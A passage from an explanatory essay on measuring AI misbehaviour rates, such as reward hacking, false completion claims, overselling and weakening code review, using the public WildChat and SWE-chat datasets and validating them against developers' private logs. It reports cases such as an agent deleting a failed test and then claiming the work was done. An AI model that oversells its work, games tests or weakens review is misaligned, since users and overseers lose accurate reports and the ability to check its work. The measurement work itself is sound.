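Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their categories as most relevant to agents: false claims of completed work, promises of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. These six categories include nearly all the tracked behaviours that resemble reward hacking, so WildChat is least reliable for estimating rates of reward hacking.

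The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 3.6 for the misalignment group, because that group's eight categories include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average. For example, the plain average of the errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 from private data is 2.6, mainly because the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The geometric mean, which one large miss affects much less, is 1.75. A few very large misses could likewise account for most of the 37. If so, an outsider should expect many forecasts for these behaviours to be moderately wrong and a few to be useless, without knowing in advance which ones.

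Even these results describe chat, since the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they provide almost no evidence about an agent that edits files for an hour.

### What outsiders can't see in the replies

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's raw reasoning, so OpenAI repeated the test with a judge that saw only tool calls and final replies. In the results from Williams and colleagues, the typical error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the additional models, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

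The effect varied by category. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident reply doesn't show whether the model had doubts. Fabricated facts should be similarly hard to judge without the model's reasoning, since OpenAI's definition requires the reasoning to indicate that the information is false. Calculator hacking leaves evidence in the tool calls, so a judge needs the reasoning less.

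Outsiders also usually lack the full deployed system that OpenAI used to generate the WildChat replies, and have only the model that the company sells to programmers. GPT-5.1, for instance, could not have shown calculator hacking without ChatGPT's browser tool. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than those an independent evaluator would make.

### Coding sessions from public repositories

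*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap left by chat data. It collects sessions from developers who use Entire, a tool that records their work with coding agents and stores the record next to the code. Developers choose to turn on the recording and to publish the results in public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. The researchers use a program to find these records, then remove personal details and passwords. In April 2026 the collection held almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 repositories, with about 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, and it has continued to grow.

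SWE-chat sessions are better suited to replay than WildChat conversations because each is linked to a saved version of the code, so outsiders can reconstruct much of what the agent was working on. OpenAI's tool simulator depended on the same kind of information. Baumann and colleagues report that another project, SWE-Together, has turned SWE-chat sessions into tasks that new agents can attempt, with a program simulating the user.

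The people in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool who work on public code, so the dataset has no sessions from companies' private codebases. In the April version, about 85% of the data came from Claude Code, and just under a fifth of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

Most failed sessions are also missing, because the record is published only when the developer saves some of the work. Suppose an agent hacks in 30 of 1,000 sessions, and developers discard all the work from half of those and from a fifth of the 970 honest ones. The public data then contain 15 hacked sessions out of 791, a rate of 1.9% instead of 3%. But if the hacks fool developers, so that they discard only a tenth of the hacked sessions, the public rate is 3.4%. Public data leave out many of the hacks that developers caught, but they also leave out failed honest sessions, so the public rate can be too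 low or too high.

Other public sources can reduce the dependence on a few projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions from 198 repositories with 14,789 sessions from 1,441 other repositories, where developers had saved their histories with a tool called SpecStory. The SpecStory data averages about 10 sessions per repository, compared with about 29 in SWE-chat. But all of this work took place in public repositories, so the larger collection provides little evidence about agents in a bank or a hospital.

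### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used SWE-chat and Transluce's own coding sessions to measure two kinds of misbehaviour. The first is *overselling*, in which the agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. For example, one agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The second is weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. Zhang counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

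| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of review |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Overselling, like a false claim of finished work in chat, is close to reward hacking. Its rate in SWE-chat looks much higher than the 0.26% of ChatGPT turns in which GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished, but it is measured per session, and SWE-chat sessions contain about ten user prompts on average. If each affected session had one severe case, the rate would be about 0.17% of turns. Including milder cases would raise it.

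Severe overselling was nearly 20 times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own work, and this difference is more informative than either rate. Pooling all the sessions would give a rate of about 1.1%, which would describe neither group. People at Transluce may supervise agents unusually closely or give them different tasks. Whatever the reason, an organisation that measured only its own sessions could badly misjudge how often agents mislead people elsewhere.

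A single user supplied almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases in SWE-chat in which agents weakened review. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 1.5% to 2.3%. Without this user, the rate would fall to about 1%, well below that interval, unless the same person also supplied a large share of all the sessions. The usual margin of error is therefore much too narrow for a claim about developers in general, as expected from the design effect.

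This user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which may explain the number of cases. Many other sessions contained no review that an agent could weaken. If half of the sessions had a review, the rate among those would be 3.8%, twice the published figure. A low rate can reflect a lack of safeguards as well as good behaviour, and a team that introduces code review may see its rate rise from zero even though its agents haven't changed.

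As Zhang warns, the results also can't rank models, because developers used different models for different work. A fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

The judging procedure may have made the rates too low. Its designers focused on avoiding false alarms among severe cases, and a second model challenged every severe flag. They also left out behaviours such as laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something.

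### Reweighting volunteers to match known use

If researchers know how often ordinary users ask for each type of task, they can reweight the volunteers' tasks to match. The table shows WildChat reweighted to the mix of tasks that Hicke and Tomlinson found among Copilot users active on ten days or fewer. The hacking rates in the table are invented.

| Task type | Hacking rate | Share in WildChat | Share in Copilot | Weight |
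|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2% | 14.5% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.05% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 0.16 |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 63.9% | 91.4% | 1.43 |
| Overall rate | | 0.36% | 0.20% | |

The adjustment nearly halves the estimate with little loss of precision. By the usual formula for unequal weights, 100,000 WildChat conversations would give about the same precision as 75,000 equally weighted ones.

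The reweighted estimate is right only if programming requests from WildChat volunteers resemble those from Copilot users. If Copilot users brought harder programming problems and the model hacked on 5% of those, the true rate would be 0.35%. The raw WildChat rate would then be almost correct, and reweighting would have made the estimate worse. Researchers can't detect such a difference from the volunteers' data alone.

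Weights can also reduce the influence of heavy users, for example by giving each person's conversations the same total weight. That would give a rate for the average user instead of a rate per conversation. This is hard to do well in WildChat because it identifies people only by their scrambled IP addresses, and one person may have several addresses or share one with others.

Reweighting cannot fix some gaps. WildChat has no long coding sessions, and its prefixes contain responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose mistakes a recent model might never make. In SWE-chat, the chance that a session is missing depends on how it ended. Correcting for that would require knowing how many hacked sessions developers abandoned, which published usage statistics don't include.

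### Validation against private data

Outsiders can't measure these errors, so Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers do it. A developer would replay a public dataset with one of its models, compare the rates with those in its private traffic, and publish the differences. The private conversations would stay inside the company. Sheahan and Carroll also call for newer public datasets with long sessions, tools and repeated visits by the same user, which WildChat lacks.

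Outsiders could use such results to correct their own estimates. If estimates from WildChat were half the real rate of false completion claims for each of a developer's last three models, an evaluator could reasonably double the estimate for the next one. If they were a third of the real rate for one model and twice the real rate for another, no correction would help, and the evaluator would know not to rely on WildChat for that behaviour. Developers would therefore have to publish the error for each behaviour and each model, not just an average such as 2.44.

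Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat, which came from people using older ChatGPT models, predicts the behaviour of other developers' models as well as OpenAI's. But Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

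This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the models' ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. A direct test would compare a company's WildChat rates with its private rates, and only that company can run it.

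Validating a public dataset against private logs also leaves outsiders relying on the developer's account of those logs. An independent team inside the company could check the comparison once, and outsiders could then use the public dataset without further access. A short visit spent this way would be more useful than one spent only reviewing the company's existing figures.

A validated dataset can lose its value once developers know others will use it to judge them. They could train their models on the published conversations, either deliberately or by scraping them with other internet text. A model might then behave better on WildChat without behaving better in real use. Developers and outside teams would have to repeat the validation for new models, preferably with conversations volunteers contributed after the models were trained. SWE-chat's continuing collection makes this possible for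 coding agents, if a developer is willing to share its private rates for comparison.
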